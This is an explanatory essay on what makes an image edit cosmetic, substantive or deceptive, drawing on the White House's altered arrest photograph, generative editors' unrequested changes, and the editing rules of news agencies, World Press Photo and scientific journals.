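# Which image edits count as harmful, and what the editing rules of journalism, science and forensics offer

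## What is an image edit, and what can make one harmful?

An image edit is a change to a picture after a camera has recorded it. It can be as small as brightening the sky or as large as adding a person to a crowd. For most of the history of photography, such edits took skill. Now a user can upload a photograph to an editing program, type a sentence such as "remove the man on the left" and get a new version within a minute or so. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, put the number of images made by Google's Nano Banana models at more than 50 billion by May 2026, including pictures made from scratch.

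The companies behind these editors have to decide which changes their systems will make, mark or refuse. News agencies, scientific journals and forensic examiners faced a similar decision much earlier because other people rely on their pictures, and they wrote rules for it.

In a photograph of an arrest on a city street, an officer holds a handcuffed woman's arm while a bystander watches from the kerb. Movement has blurred the officer's free hand. Someone might ask for five edits: brighten the picture, crop it, blur the bystander's face, sharpen the officer's hand, and make the woman look as if she is crying. These edits and a few similar ones cover the main kinds.

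| Kind of edit | What it does | In the arrest photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Changes brightness, contrast or colour | Brighten the street |
| Crop | Discards part of the frame | Trim to the woman and the officer |
| Retouching | Alters the detail of something already there | Blur the bystander's face |
| Removal | Takes something out and fills the gap | Erase the bystander |
| Insertion | Adds something the camera did not record | Put tears on the woman's face |
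| Compositing | Joins parts of two or more pictures | Paste in an officer from another frame |
| Upscaling and sharpening | Adds pixels or steepens edges | Sharpen the officer's hand |

These kinds of edit overlap. For example, making a face look like it is crying convincingly requires inserting tears and retouching the mouth and brow. We also can't tell much about an edit's importance from the name of the operation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues rated 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 under similar headings (removing objects, removing people, changing the background, extending the frame, enhancing, restoring, relighting), and they counted removing blemishes as removing objects. That is reasonable in a survey of what customers want, but too coarse for judging harm, because removing a pimple and removing a gun would fall under the same heading.

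### How software changes a picture

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Write each number as a fraction between 0 (none) and 1 (full strength). A conventional filter computes new numbers from the old ones by a fixed rule. Brightening often uses gamma correction, which raises every value x to a power γ. With γ = 0.5, a dark value of 0.04 becomes 0.2, while a bright 0.81 becomes only 0.9, so the shadows lift much more than the highlights. Contrast adjustment uses an S-shaped curve. Zhao and Brown (2026), in *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement*, give one version:

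new value = x^a / (x^a + (c(1 − x))^b)

With a = b = 2 and c = 1, a value of 0.25 falls to 0.1, 0.75 rises to 0.9, and 0.5 stays the same.

Some filters also use a pixel's neighbours. Blurring replaces each value with an average of the values around it. Simple sharpening subtracts that local average from the pixel's value and adds the difference to the pixel, so a pixel of 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.5 becomes 0.7. Anyone with the settings and the original (the first recorded file, or an exact copy, kept unaltered) can repeat the arithmetic and get the same result.

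An editor that follows written instructions works differently. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, described the design of one, built by the company Black Forest Labs:

1. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, which describe patches of the picture instead of single pixels.
2. The system converts the typed instruction into numbers as well.
3. A neural network starts from random noise and turns it, in steps, into the compressed form of a new picture. The photograph and the instruction both steer every step.
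4. A decoder expands the result into pixels.

The network learns p(x | y, c), the probability of an output picture x given an input picture y and an instruction c. During training it receives the correct output mixed with noise ε, z = (1 − t)x + tε, where t is the proportion of noise. It learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. Following the predicted direction backwards from pure noise produces a picture.

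This is a generative edit, in which a model produces new picture content instead of transforming recorded values by a fixed rule. The network redraws the pavement using the old one as a guide, and although training encourages a faithful copy, no step guarantees one. Compression alone also changes the picture. When Batifol and colleagues passed photographs through their encoder and decoder without editing them, the result differed from the input by roughly 7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and theirs was the most accurate of the five encoders they compared.

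An edit may therefore change areas that nobody mentioned. Zhao and Brown examined pictures that Nano Banana Pro had edited under instructions only to improve tone or lighting. Some had shifted content, distorted faces and lettering, new clouds, or extra people in the background. Their main test used 285 scenes picked by hand for such visible faults, so it doesn't show how often the faults occur in ordinary use. In a smaller trial on 20 scenes, they varied the wording and scored how much of the output their own network could not match to the input, so lower scores were better. A request to make the picture "more vivid and aesthetically pleasing" scored 0.083. Adding strict orders to preserve everything lowered the score to 0.054, and a request that named only colour, contrast and tonal balance scored 0.045.

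Newer editors also change parts of a face they were not asked to change. In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) used five commercial editing configurations, all current in November 2026, to tighten the jaw and neck or reshape the nose on synthetic faces. Every prompt included an instruction not to smooth skin or remove wrinkles, but jawline edits still smoothed the forehead and the skin around the eyes. The median change in this protected zone, measured as average colour difference, was 3.14, compared with 6.6 in the region the prompt named. Ilyosbekov then pasted only the requested region of each edited image onto the original image, which reduced the change in the protected zone to 0.04. The pilot was small (15 faces, one output per condition). FLUX 3 reshaped noses and left the protected zone almost unchanged, so this kind of editing does not always cause spillover of this size.

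Developers treat unrequested changes as a defect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Where to Edit*, built their method around examples in which an editing model beautified a person and moved an elephant without being asked to. *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for editing models, includes a comparison that scores only how well a model preserves everything outside the requested change.

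### Cosmetic, substantive and deceptive alteration

A cosmetic alteration changes how a picture looks without changing what a viewer can learn from it about its subject. A substantive alteration adds, removes or changes some of that information. Moderately brightening the picture of the arrest is a cosmetic alteration, but adding the tears is a substantive one.

The other requests have to be judged on their details. Cropping out a second officer with a raised baton withholds relevant information from the viewer, while cropping out empty pavement does not. Sharpening the hand with the neighbour rule is enhancement, which means processing meant to make a picture or its details easier to see. A generative model may instead draw fingers, or an object between them, that the camera never resolved. Blurring the bystander's face is substantive because viewers can no longer tell who stood there, but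 most people would still think it harmless or even considerate.

Fixed rules and generative models can each make both cosmetic and substantive changes. For example, a tone curve that sets every value below 0.2 to zero will black out a dim doorway and anyone standing in it. According to The Conversation, the photo agency Getty Images accepts colour adjustment and the removal of red eye or lens dust but prohibits "extreme" colour or light adjustments.

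An alteration is deceptive if it is presented so that viewers form a false belief about what the picture records. A careful comparison with the original can usually show whether a change is cosmetic or substantive, but whether it deceives also depends on the caption, the setting and the audience. When an editor blurs a bystander's face, viewers can see that something is missing, so they aren't misled. Replacing the face with a generated one would protect the bystander's privacy about as well, but viewers would be wrong about who was there unless a caption told them of the swap.

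The request for tears has a real counterpart. On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's expression in it was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted what looked like the same photograph with tears running down her face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. The caption called her a "far-left agitator". The post did not disclose the change, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. Her husband's video of the arrest runs for more than seven minutes, and she never appears to cry in it, according to Brook and Raza (2026), *Minnesota activist released after she catches White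 House manipulating images*.

A White House spokesman called the picture a meme, and some viewers probably read it that way. In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, says that people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme at once, but their grandparents might not, because it looks real. The picture was realistic, came from an official account and had a caption reporting an actual arrest, so viewers who had not seen Noem's post had little reason to suspect the tears were fake. For them the alteration was deceptive, whatever its makers intended.

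An edit can deceive people without anyone intending it to. A user who asks for a brighter street and receives a picture with an extra pedestrian may be misled by it and share it in good faith. Breaking an editing rule also does not always amount to deception. Photo agencies withdrew a retouched family portrait of the Princess of Wales because it failed their editing standards, but The Conversation points out that this did not make it a fake.

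### False belief and wrongs to the person depicted

An edited picture can cause harm by making viewers believe something false. In Levy Armstrong's case, her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that the post was prejudicing potential jurors. Lawyers outside the case were less sure of its consequences. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman argued that the altered picture made her look weak and scared, which some people might interpret as guilt; Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, expected no dismissal of charges and no meaningful sanction from a judge.

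Kushner's second complaint was that it was "a huge insult" to show his client behaving in a way she had not behaved. This complaint concerns a wrong to the depicted person, meaning the real, identifiable person in the picture, who is often not the one asking for the edit. An honest caption would not remove this wrong. If the White House had written "edited with AI" under the photograph, viewers would have had no false belief about the arrest, but a government account would still have shown a named woman in invented distress. She had asked the agents to treat her with dignity and had objected to one of them filming her, Brook and Raza reported.

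Either harm can occur without the other. Raising the water level in a photograph of an empty flooded street wrongs nobody in the picture, but it could mislead an insurer. In the surgical previews that Ilyosbekov studied, showing patients a different jawline at their request is useful, but Ilyosbekov notes that the same edit is harmful when made to a photograph of someone who has not consented. The two harms need different remedies. A label can correct a false belief but does little about an insult. Consent can remove the wrong to the person depicted, but it does not protect viewers. For example, a claimant may agree to a faked injury in a picture meant for an insurer.

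### Policies, specifications and provenance records

A company can act on these distinctions in its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, including political and sexual ones, violate the company's policies. To enforce those policies, OpenAI uses software that checks the typed request before generation begins, and a separate model then examines any uploaded pictures and the finished image before the user sees it.

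A behaviour specification sets out in writing how a model should respond to requests, which can include responses other than complying or refusing. If a user asks a model to edit the picture of the arrested woman so that she is crying, the model might ask what the picture is for, or offer an obvious cartoon instead.

A provenance record is information, attached to a file or hidden in it, about how the file was made and changed. One form is signed metadata, which consists of statements that accompany the file and a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard. In an example from C2PA's guidance for implementers, a newspaper editor crops a photograph and adds a vignette, and the record lists both operations and points back to the original photograph. The standard's vocabulary of edits, as listed in the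 software library Docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, separates colour adjustments from edits that affect the "editorial" meaning of the content, which is close to the distinction between cosmetic and substantive edits. Under the principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, however, the standard should cover only whether a record's statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the record is good or bad.

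The other form is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that software can detect. OpenAI now adds one, Google DeepMind's SynthID, alongside signed metadata. The Intercept ran Google's SynthID detector on the crying picture of Levy Armstrong. The first test indicated that Google's AI tools had altered it, but a later one indicated that it was authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy. Firmer evidence that she had not cried came from her husband's video and Noem's earlier post.

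## What may a news photographer change?

News organisations let photographers adjust how a picture looks but not what is in it. It can be hard to tell where one becomes the other, and four bodies have published rules that try to define the boundary. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) is a professional body for visual journalists in the United States. The Associated Press (AP) and Reuters are agencies that supply pictures to other news outlets. World Press Photo, a foundation in Amsterdam, runs an international photojournalism contest and compares finalists' pictures with the original camera files.

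### The agencies and the NPPA

In its statement of news values, the Associated Press (2024) bans digital alteration of any element in a photograph, with some exceptions. Photographers may crop a picture, convert it to greyscale, remove sensor dust and scratches, and make normal corrections to tone and colour. They may also dodge and burn (lighten or darken one part of the picture). They should keep all these edits to the minimum needed for clear and accurate reproduction. They may not blur a background, darken it until it vanishes or correct red eye. The agency's standards page, *Telling the Story*, had the same photo rules in December 2025.

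AP's ban on red-eye correction looks excessive, since nobody who sees the effect believes that the person had red pupils, and Getty Images allows the correction. But the ban spares photographers from deciding which features of a face matter.

AP based its exceptions on darkroom practice. When the agency moved to digital processing in 1990, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, wrote a policy memo that Nieman Reports has republished. He told staff that the questions might be new, but "the answers all come from old values". The early policy quoted in Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* allowed only established printing methods, such as dodging, burning and cropping, and required photographers to state any abnormal colour or tone in the caption.

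Reuters sets much the same limits but gives more detailed software rules. Its photographers may use the cloning tool, which copies one patch of a picture over another, only to clear dust. In an account that CBS News published, the agency declared "zero tolerance" for using it to remove, move, copy or add anything. A list of permitted Photoshop steps that matches Reuters' own, copied in Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011), gives settings for sharpening: 300%, radius 0.3, threshold 0. These settings add three times the difference between a pixel and its local average, but the radius is so small that the average is nearly the pixel's own value. Under this list, photographers may not sharpen only a selected area, such as the officer's hand in the arrest photograph. Other entries are vaguer, such as "subtle" burning and "excessive" lightening. Reuters may have changed the details since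 2011.

The NPPA puts more weight on whether a change misleads. Under its code, reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, members should preserve the integrity of a picture's content and context, and not manipulate images in ways that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. When it condemned the White House's altered arrest picture, the association similarly objected to edits that alter what a scene shows, distort its context or "convey a false impression", according to PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026).

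For most edits, asking whether the content changed leads to the same decision as asking whether the change misleads. The bystander's blurred face is an exception, because the content has changed but viewers can see that it has. The NPPA's older statement of principle left less room for such cases. Under the NPPA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, altering editorial content "in any degree" is a breach. iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography* dates the statement's first approval to 1990, the year of Alabiso's memo.

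All these rules apply to pictures offered as photographs. David Campbell surveyed news organisations' practices for World Press Photo and found that they require a label such as "photo-illustration" on any image altered for illustration (reprinted in *The Integrity of The Image*, 2025). The Associated Press does not accept a label alone. Its designers may combine a cut-out head with a company logo, but the result must obviously be a graphic and not look like a photograph.

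### World Press Photo's rules for 2026

The World Press Photo contest has more detailed rules than the agencies, with examples from entries that earlier juries and organisers rejected. Its *What counts as manipulation* allows only single frames, so photographers cannot enter double exposures or stitched panoramas. They may not add, rearrange, reverse, distort or remove people or objects within the frame. They may crop out "extraneous details" and remove sensor dust or scratches on scanned negatives.

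Even a small edit can break the rule on content. The examples of forbidden removals include marks on a person's body, small objects, shadows and spots of reflected light. Forbidden additions include painted-in details and a strip of border copied outwards to allow a neat crop. Removing a pimple excludes a picture just as removing a gun does, though it can do far less harm.

Photographers may adjust colour or convert an image to greyscale if this does not change the content. They may not shift the hue so far that the colours diverge from the originals. They also may not change density, contrast, colour or saturation in ways that significantly alter the content by hiding or eliminating information, and the jury decides what is significant.

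World Press Photo also counts some actions taken before the picture is shot as manipulation. Photographers must not stage or recreate an event in order to mislead. They may photograph a deliberate re-enactment if it serves the story and they are open about it. If they direct someone posing for a portrait, the caption must include the directions, and the portrait must not show people doing things they would not ordinarily do.

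The organisers ban synthetic images and generative fill, in which a model adds new content to a selected area. They allow AI enhancement tools that add no new information, remove no information the camera captured, and don't significantly change the image as a whole. These can include limited noise reduction, automatic levels and object selection for local adjustments. The organisers ban AI enlargers, naming Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because these tools rely on generative models, which introduce new information to enlarge and sharpen a picture.

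World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* also require photographers using phones to shoot in the standard mode. This excludes portrait mode, panoramas and HDR, which combines several exposures to keep detail in both shadows and highlights. The rule is hard to apply consistently because many phones also merge several frames in their standard mode.

The consequences depend on the kind of breach.

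| What the organisers find | What happens |
|---|---|
| People or objects added, removed, rearranged, reversed or distorted | They exclude the entry |
| A synthetic image or generative fill | They disqualify the entry automatically |
| An AI enlarger | The tool breaches the rules at once, however lightly the photographer used it |
| No original camera file | They exclude the entry |
| Colours far from the original, or toning that hides information | The global jury discusses the entry and decides |
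| AI noise reduction or automatic adjustments | The organisers and the global jury decide how much is acceptable |
| Staging or a misleading caption | Fact-checkers look into it after the jury has chosen the winners |

World Press Photo asks entrants in the later rounds of its contest for the file as the camera recorded it. Its *Verification process* accepts one raw file, which holds the sensor's unprocessed data. A photographer who has only JPEGs must send at least seven frames: the entry, three taken before it and three taken after. Two independent analysts then compare the original with the entry to see what changed.

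These are the rules for the 2026 contest. Entries for the 2027 contest open on 1 December 2026, and the ban on generative fill and fully generated images continues, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

### Generative tools in the newsroom

The Associated Press (AP) does not alter any elements of its photos, video or audio, so it does not let staff use generative AI to add or remove any. It also refuses to transmit AI-generated images that it suspects are false depictions of reality, as Poynter (2023) reported. AP has been more willing to experiment with generative AI for text. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes using it to translate AP stories into Spanish, with a Spanish-language editor correcting the result.

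The ban on adding or removing elements also affects how a photographer can adjust tone. A photographer may brighten a street, but a generative editor asked to do this may also change the lettering or add a pedestrian, as in the faults that Zhao and Brown collected. The resulting picture would break the rule even though the request was allowed. An AP photographer could rely on a tone curve not to add or remove anything, but would have to check a generated version against the original before sending it.

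Many newsrooms were slower to write rules for pictures than for text. The Poynter Institute, a journalism school, expanded its template for newsroom AI policies because editors had been asking what their visual teams were allowed to do (Poynter, 2025). The Society of Professional Journalists revised its general code in 2026, partly because of AI. It added a line that "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness" (quoted in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*).

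### Why a harmless motive is no excuse

News readers were not at the scene, so they take a photograph as evidence of what was in front of the lens. According to World Press Photo's *Why manipulation matters*, the organization has rules because audiences should be able to trust that a winning picture is an accurate and fair representation of what the photographer witnessed.

If photographers could remove whatever they considered irrelevant, readers would have to trust their judgement as well as their honesty. Readers could not check that judgement, because they would never see what was removed. The photographer may not be able to judge relevance either, since a parked car that seems irrelevant to a street scene on the day may be evidence a month later.

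Some outlets permit changes to parts of a picture that have nothing to do with its news content. The Online News Association's *Photos and video* warns that this risks a slippery slope towards altering more and more critical elements. This argument depends on a prediction about how people behave, so it is a weaker basis for the rule than the reader's inability to check.

A case from 2007 gives the prediction some support. Allan Detrich, a photographer at the Toledo Blade in Ohio, photographed a college baseball team kneeling before banners for teammates who had died in a bus crash. Other newspapers' pictures of the scene showed a pair of legs behind one of the banners, but his did not. The Blade checked his recent work and found many more alterations, a lot of which removed background objects such as poles and wires. iMediaEthics put the total at about 80 doctored pictures. Detrich lost his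 job. Small removals had become a habit, although that doesn't prove they would have led to worse ones. More immediately, the newspaper could no longer trust any of his pictures.

Critics have asked whether the penalties are proportionate. AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelancer on its Pulitzer-winning team of photographers covering the war in Syria, after he removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture taken there. AP also removed all his photographs from its public archive, the Toronto Star reported, and some people thought this too harsh because the edit had not altered the picture's meaning. The Star's public editor called the edit a clear violation and commended AP for disclosing it.

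The critics' case is weak on the picture itself. Removing the camera was a substantive alteration because its presence showed that another journalist was working within a few feet of the fighter, which viewers might want to know. The critics have a better case about the archive, since AP also withdrew pictures in which it had found nothing wrong.

Agencies apply the same standard to pictures from other people. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a portrait of the Princess of Wales with her three children. Several agencies distributed it but withdrew it within hours after noticing signs of editing, including a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan. They used a "kill order", which The Conversation explains is an instruction to stop distribution at once. The princess apologised the next day and said she had been experimenting with editing, as many amateur photographers do.

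The misaligned sleeve mattered more than it would in most family portraits because the princess had been out of public view since an operation in January. Rumours about her health were widespread, and people were studying the picture as evidence of how she was. The palace did not release the unedited version, so the agencies couldn't establish whether the changes went beyond such details.

In a similar earlier case, AP retracted portraits of two dead soldiers after learning that the US Army, which had supplied them, had altered them digitally. Bob Owen, a Texas news photographer, had pointed out that the two pictures seemed identical except for the faces, names and ranks, according to RCFP's *Army Sends AP Doctored Portraits of Two Slain Soldiers*. Even if the Army only wanted a dignified portrait of each soldier, readers would have assumed that each had posed for the picture.

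### The exclusions of 2015 and the trouble with toning

World Press Photo introduced its first rule on manipulation in 2009 and began requiring original files in 2014. In 2015 the jury rejected 22% of the entries that had reached the penultimate round, up from 8% the year before, according to iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries* (2015). Sports pictures fared worst. The jury awarded only a first and a second prize for sports stories because "there was nothing left", the managing director, Lars Boering, told the British Journal of Photography's *Image manipulation hits World Press Photo* (2015).

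Boering blamed the urge to improve a picture's looks. In a statement quoted by Poynter (2015), he described photographers removing small details to "clean up" an image, or toning so heavily that they materially changed it. The 22% therefore measures rule-breaking among photographers competing for a prize, not how many meant to deceive or how often altered pictures appear in daily news. The demand for original files can't explain the rise, since it applied in both years. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016) reported that the share fell in 2016 to 16% of 174 finalists, or about 28 entries.

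World Press Photo also disqualified a 2015 winner over a false location, according to the British Journal of Photography's *World Press withdraws more images* (2015). Giovanni Troilo's series was about the Belgian city of Charleroi, but he had taken one of the pictures elsewhere. Comparing that picture with its camera file would not have revealed this if the picture was unedited. The contest now has an outside research team check the winners' captions, including places and dates.

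The exclusions also drew a complaint that the rule was too vague to follow. In an open letter in *World Press Photo 2015 controversy*, Colton (2015) approved of taking a stand but asked how photographers could know what toning was acceptable without examples from the organisers. He also pointed to a prize-winning series that he thought looked nothing like reality. World Press Photo held an international consultation that year and revised its rules for 2016. It now publishes videos that use other photographs to reproduce the colour changes that led to past exclusions.

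Examples clarify the rules, but they don't define how much editing is too much. *Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014) found that news organisations usually permit "minor" adjustments and prohibit "excessive" ones. The people Campbell consulted judged case by case and doubted that anyone would ever draw a clear line between the two. Some newspapers, such as The Charlotte Observer, have tried. It told its photographers in 2003 that they could not burn down or aggressively tone a background "under any circumstance", but someone still has to decide what counts as aggressive (Charlotte Observer, 2003).

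Campbell also concluded that the comparison with the darkroom was no longer a useful guide, because most digital cameras capture data that software has to process before there is any picture to look at. No untouched image exists to serve as the standard for "original colours". This is a much bigger problem for colour than for content. Two programs may render the sky differently from the same raw file, but a man standing in the doorway will normally appear in both versions. This may be why World Press Photo can exclude an entry outright if a person has been removed, but leaves a suspiciously dark sky to a jury.

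Heavy toning can still have the same effect as removing something from a photo, as when it blacks out a doorway and the man in it. World Press Photo prohibits toning that eliminates information, but in such cases the jury has to decide whether the loss is significant. AP has responded with training. In Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*, the agency accepted that "words alone cannot address every possible nuance" of tone and shading, and that its more than 350 staff photographers and photo editors needed guidance as well as a code.

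### Crops that mislead

All four bodies let photographers crop, although a crop can remove more than a cloning tool and can misrepresent a scene even when the motive is innocent. In January 2020, AP distributed a picture of young climate activists at Davos after cropping out Vanessa Nakate, a Ugandan who was the only Black activist in the group. AP said the photographer had cropped the picture to improve the composition by removing a distracting building. After Nakate protested, AP apologised and sent out the full frame.

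One argument for treating crops leniently is that viewers know the scene continues beyond the frame, but assume that whatever appears inside it was really there. Another is that a photographer who steps closer before taking the picture also leaves things out. A crop can still mislead, because viewers can't tell what it removed, such as a second officer with a raised baton.

The codes deal with this mostly through general duties. AP requires that changes be the minimum necessary, in cropping as well as tone, and the NPPA asks members to preserve context. World Press Photo permits only crops that remove extraneous details, so photographers may not crop out something important. It also requires that the content and edit of a photograph represent people accurately and comprehensively. Its analysts could check the camera file to see what the photographer cropped out, but newspaper readers don't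 have that file.

### Faces that need hiding

Bans on altering content are hardest to defend when the alteration would protect someone. Many circulating copies of AP's code absolutely forbid hiding a person's identity. The version that Poynter (2011) reproduced bars photographers from obscuring anyone's face or identity with Photoshop or any other editing tool, with no exception even for a witness whom a gang might recognise.

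The Associated Press (AP) has since softened this. In its 2024 text, AP still tells staff not to blur or pixelate faces in its own pictures to grant anonymity. Staff should instead photograph the person in silhouette or use a shadow on a wall. If these techniques fail, a senior manager may grant a rare exception. With a manager's approval, AP also distributes pictures from outside sources, such as government authorities, in which somebody has already hidden a face, and it discloses who hid it. AP's standards page from December 2025 has no passage on hidden faces.

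AP's preference makes sense if a photograph is testimony, because a silhouette hides the person without changing anything the camera recorded. The photographer and subject can also agree on it in advance. In *What to expect when you’re interviewed by AP*, Tom Kent writes that the agency "almost never" obscures a face but can sometimes shoot from an angle that does not identify the person. He advises interviewees to raise the matter with the photographer.

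According to findings reprinted in *The Integrity of The Image*, some other news organisations allow blurring where the law requires it or where they judge it necessary. A visible blur does not mislead viewers, so AP's resistance to it is harder to justify than its ban on cloning.

World Press Photo asks photographers to consider hiding the identity of children at risk, such as refugees and former child combatants. But its ban on altering content makes no exception for blurring faces, so entrants are safest hiding a child's identity while taking the picture, for example by photographing the child in shadow. A photographer who has only a picture of a recognisable child may have to keep it out of the contest.

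## What may a scientist change in a published figure?

Many pictures in scientific papers are measurements. The western blot, a common example, shows how much of a particular protein a sample contains. Researchers break open cells, separate the proteins by size in a slab of gel, transfer them to a membrane and add an antibody that marks only the protein they are looking for. They then photograph the membrane, which appears as a grey rectangle with one column, or lane, for each sample and a dark band wherever the marked protein has collected. The band's position shows the protein's size, and its darkness shows roughly how much there is.

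Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug stops cells from making a certain protein. Its blot has a dark band in the lane for untreated cells, and the team's result is the blank space at the same height in the lane for treated cells. People could compare the White House's crying picture of Levy Armstrong with a video and an earlier copy of the photograph, but readers of the team's paper have no second picture of the blot, and repeating the experiment could take them months.

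Even a change in tone can alter a measurement. *Appropriate Image Processing*, a guide that Japan's medical research agency, AMED, updated in March 2025, explains that if a picture keeps brightness proportional to what the camera received, a band with twice the signal implies about twice the protein. If two bands have signals of 0.25 and 0.5 above the background, multiplying both by 1.5 gives 0.375 and 0.75, so the second is still double the first. An S-shaped contrast curve like Zhao and Brown's can turn the original signals into 0.1 and 0.5, making the second band look five times as strong as the first. A news photographer could apply the same curve to many street scenes without changing what viewers learn from them.

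### The rules since 2004

In 2004 Mike Rossner and Kenneth Yamada, editors at the Journal of Cell Biology, published an article on how journals should protect the integrity of images. Many journals at the time gave authors little or no guidance on altering images, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tackling Science's Nasty Photoshop Problem* (2025). The Journal of Cell Biology barred authors from enhancing, obscuring, moving, removing or introducing any specific feature within an image. The publisher Elsevier bases its current policy on that rule, according to its guidance for editors, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*. The New England Journal of Medicine uses almost the same words.

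Authors may adjust brightness, contrast or colour, but most leading journals require the same adjustment across the whole image, so a scientist may not darken a single band. This is stricter than the news agencies' rule, which lets an AP photographer darken one corner of a picture. If a figure compares two images, the authors must process both the same way, since strengthening only the untreated lane would exaggerate the drug's effect.

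The rules on dust also differ. News photographers may remove it, but AMED advises scientists not to use a touch-up tool even for dust unless they have to, because others may think they were removing inconvenient data. Stricter advice suits scientific images because a speck of dust, a stain and a weak band can all look like small grey marks on a blot, while dust in a street photograph is usually easy to recognise.

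An adjustment to the whole image can still hide something. Strong contrast, for example, can erase a faint band along with the background. Nature's publisher discourages high-contrast blots for this reason, and the EMBO Journal, a molecular biology journal, asks authors to keep the grey background visible. When a weak signal is visible only at high contrast, AMED suggests printing a series of versions with increasing contrast or supplying the original as well.

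News agencies don't let photographers combine pictures, but journals let scientists do so if they mark the join. Authors may leave out irrelevant lanes and put the rest side by side, with a line or gap at the border and an explanation in the legend. They may not combine cells from several microscope views into what looks like a single view. Journals also accept some non-linear changes, such as gamma correction, if authors disclose them.

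Journals' rules differ. As of January 2025, the BMJ asked authors only to describe any cleaning or enhancement clearly, and The Lancet had no guidelines on image processing. JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, let authors crop a picture to hide a patient's identity as long as they did not remove relevant information. AP is much more reluctant to hide a face after a picture is taken.

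Many journals now also ask for the source data, the uncropped and unprocessed images behind a figure. The Journal of Cell Biology requires them for every gel and blot, with a box marking where the authors cropped. Nature's journals publish them alongside the paper. Others only warn authors that an editor may request them. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that Wiley's journals tell authors to keep their originals for five years. An editor who has the source data can see what the authors changed without relying on their description. Criminal courts need originals for similar reasons.

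### The three levels

Rules about edits don't cover what an editor should do after finding a breach, so the publishers' association STM formed a working group to settle this, with members from eight publishers and journal groups, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley. The group posted a draft in September 2021 and released the final recommendations that December. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* and Cactus Life Sciences' *8 major publishers unite to solve the image manipulation problem* describe the draft's three levels and the action for each.

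| Level | What the editor finds | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beautified images or careless mistakes in some panels, with no evidence of intent to mislead and no effect on the conclusions | Ask for source data and an explanation, then accept a corrected figure; telling the authors' institution is optional | Publish a correction |
| 2 | Significant, undeclared changes that go beyond normal practice and alter what the key data show; only a formal investigation could rule out intent to mislead | Ask for source data and an explanation, and notify the institution; allow a revision if the explanation, the data and the severity of the change justify it | Retract the paper, replace it with a corrected version, or publish a correction |
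| 3 | Severe manipulation, misleading selection or cropping, or mislabelled or duplicated images in more than one place, with unequivocal evidence of fabrication or concealment and of intent to mislead | Reject the paper unless the authors have a compelling explanation and source data; notify the institution, and any other journal that has published the same images | Publish an expression of concern (a public warning about the paper), and retract it unless the authors have a compelling explanation and all the source data |

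Pesquisa FAPESP lists adjusting contrast to highlight a finding as an example of Level 1, and flipping or repositioning bands as an example of Level 2. In a similar table from the University of Iowa (2024), Level II includes contrast so extreme that it deletes the background, and Level III includes inserting or deleting a band.

The levels combine three considerations: how severe the change is, whether it was an error or deliberate, and how it affects the paper's main conclusion. Some cases don't fit neatly into one level. An author may undermine the main finding by accidentally swapping two blots. Another may try to mislead readers by erasing a stain that seems damaging but is harmless, which leaves the finding intact. Sowmya Swaminathan of Springer Nature, who presented the scheme to other editors, said that intent does not finally decide the outcome. The most important factor is whether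 the article's claim still stands, according to Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues*. Level 1 problems can also lead to more severe action if there are so many that editors lose confidence in the findings.

### The same clean-up at each level

Suppose the author covered a grey mark in the treated lane of the drug experiment with clean background copied from beside it. This could be a Level 1 or a Level 3 case, even if the tool and the number of changed pixels were the same in both.

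If the mark was a stain near the top of the lane, far from where the protein would appear, this is a Level 1 case. The author sends the original when the editor asks and explains that the stain looked untidy. Slides from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, list cleaning up a background with the eraser tool among "beautification and processing mistakes". The editor asks for a figure with the stain restored, and the conclusion stands. Removing the stain was still a substantive alteration, because the stain could have shown readers how clean the experiment was.

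The case becomes Level 2 if the mark was exactly where the protein's band would be. The paper claims that the drug removes all of the protein, and the mark could be either a stain or protein that the drug failed to remove. The editor cannot rule out an intent to mislead, so she informs the author's university and asks for the original image and repeats of the experiment. If the repeats are blank at that spot, she may accept a corrected figure. If they show a faint band there, the claim is wrong, even if the author believed it.

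In a Level 3 case, the original image has a clear band under the patch, and patches hide bands in three other figures too. The author had first sent the editor an already patched image as the original. This is evidence of concealment as well as manipulation, so the editor rejects the paper and notifies the university.

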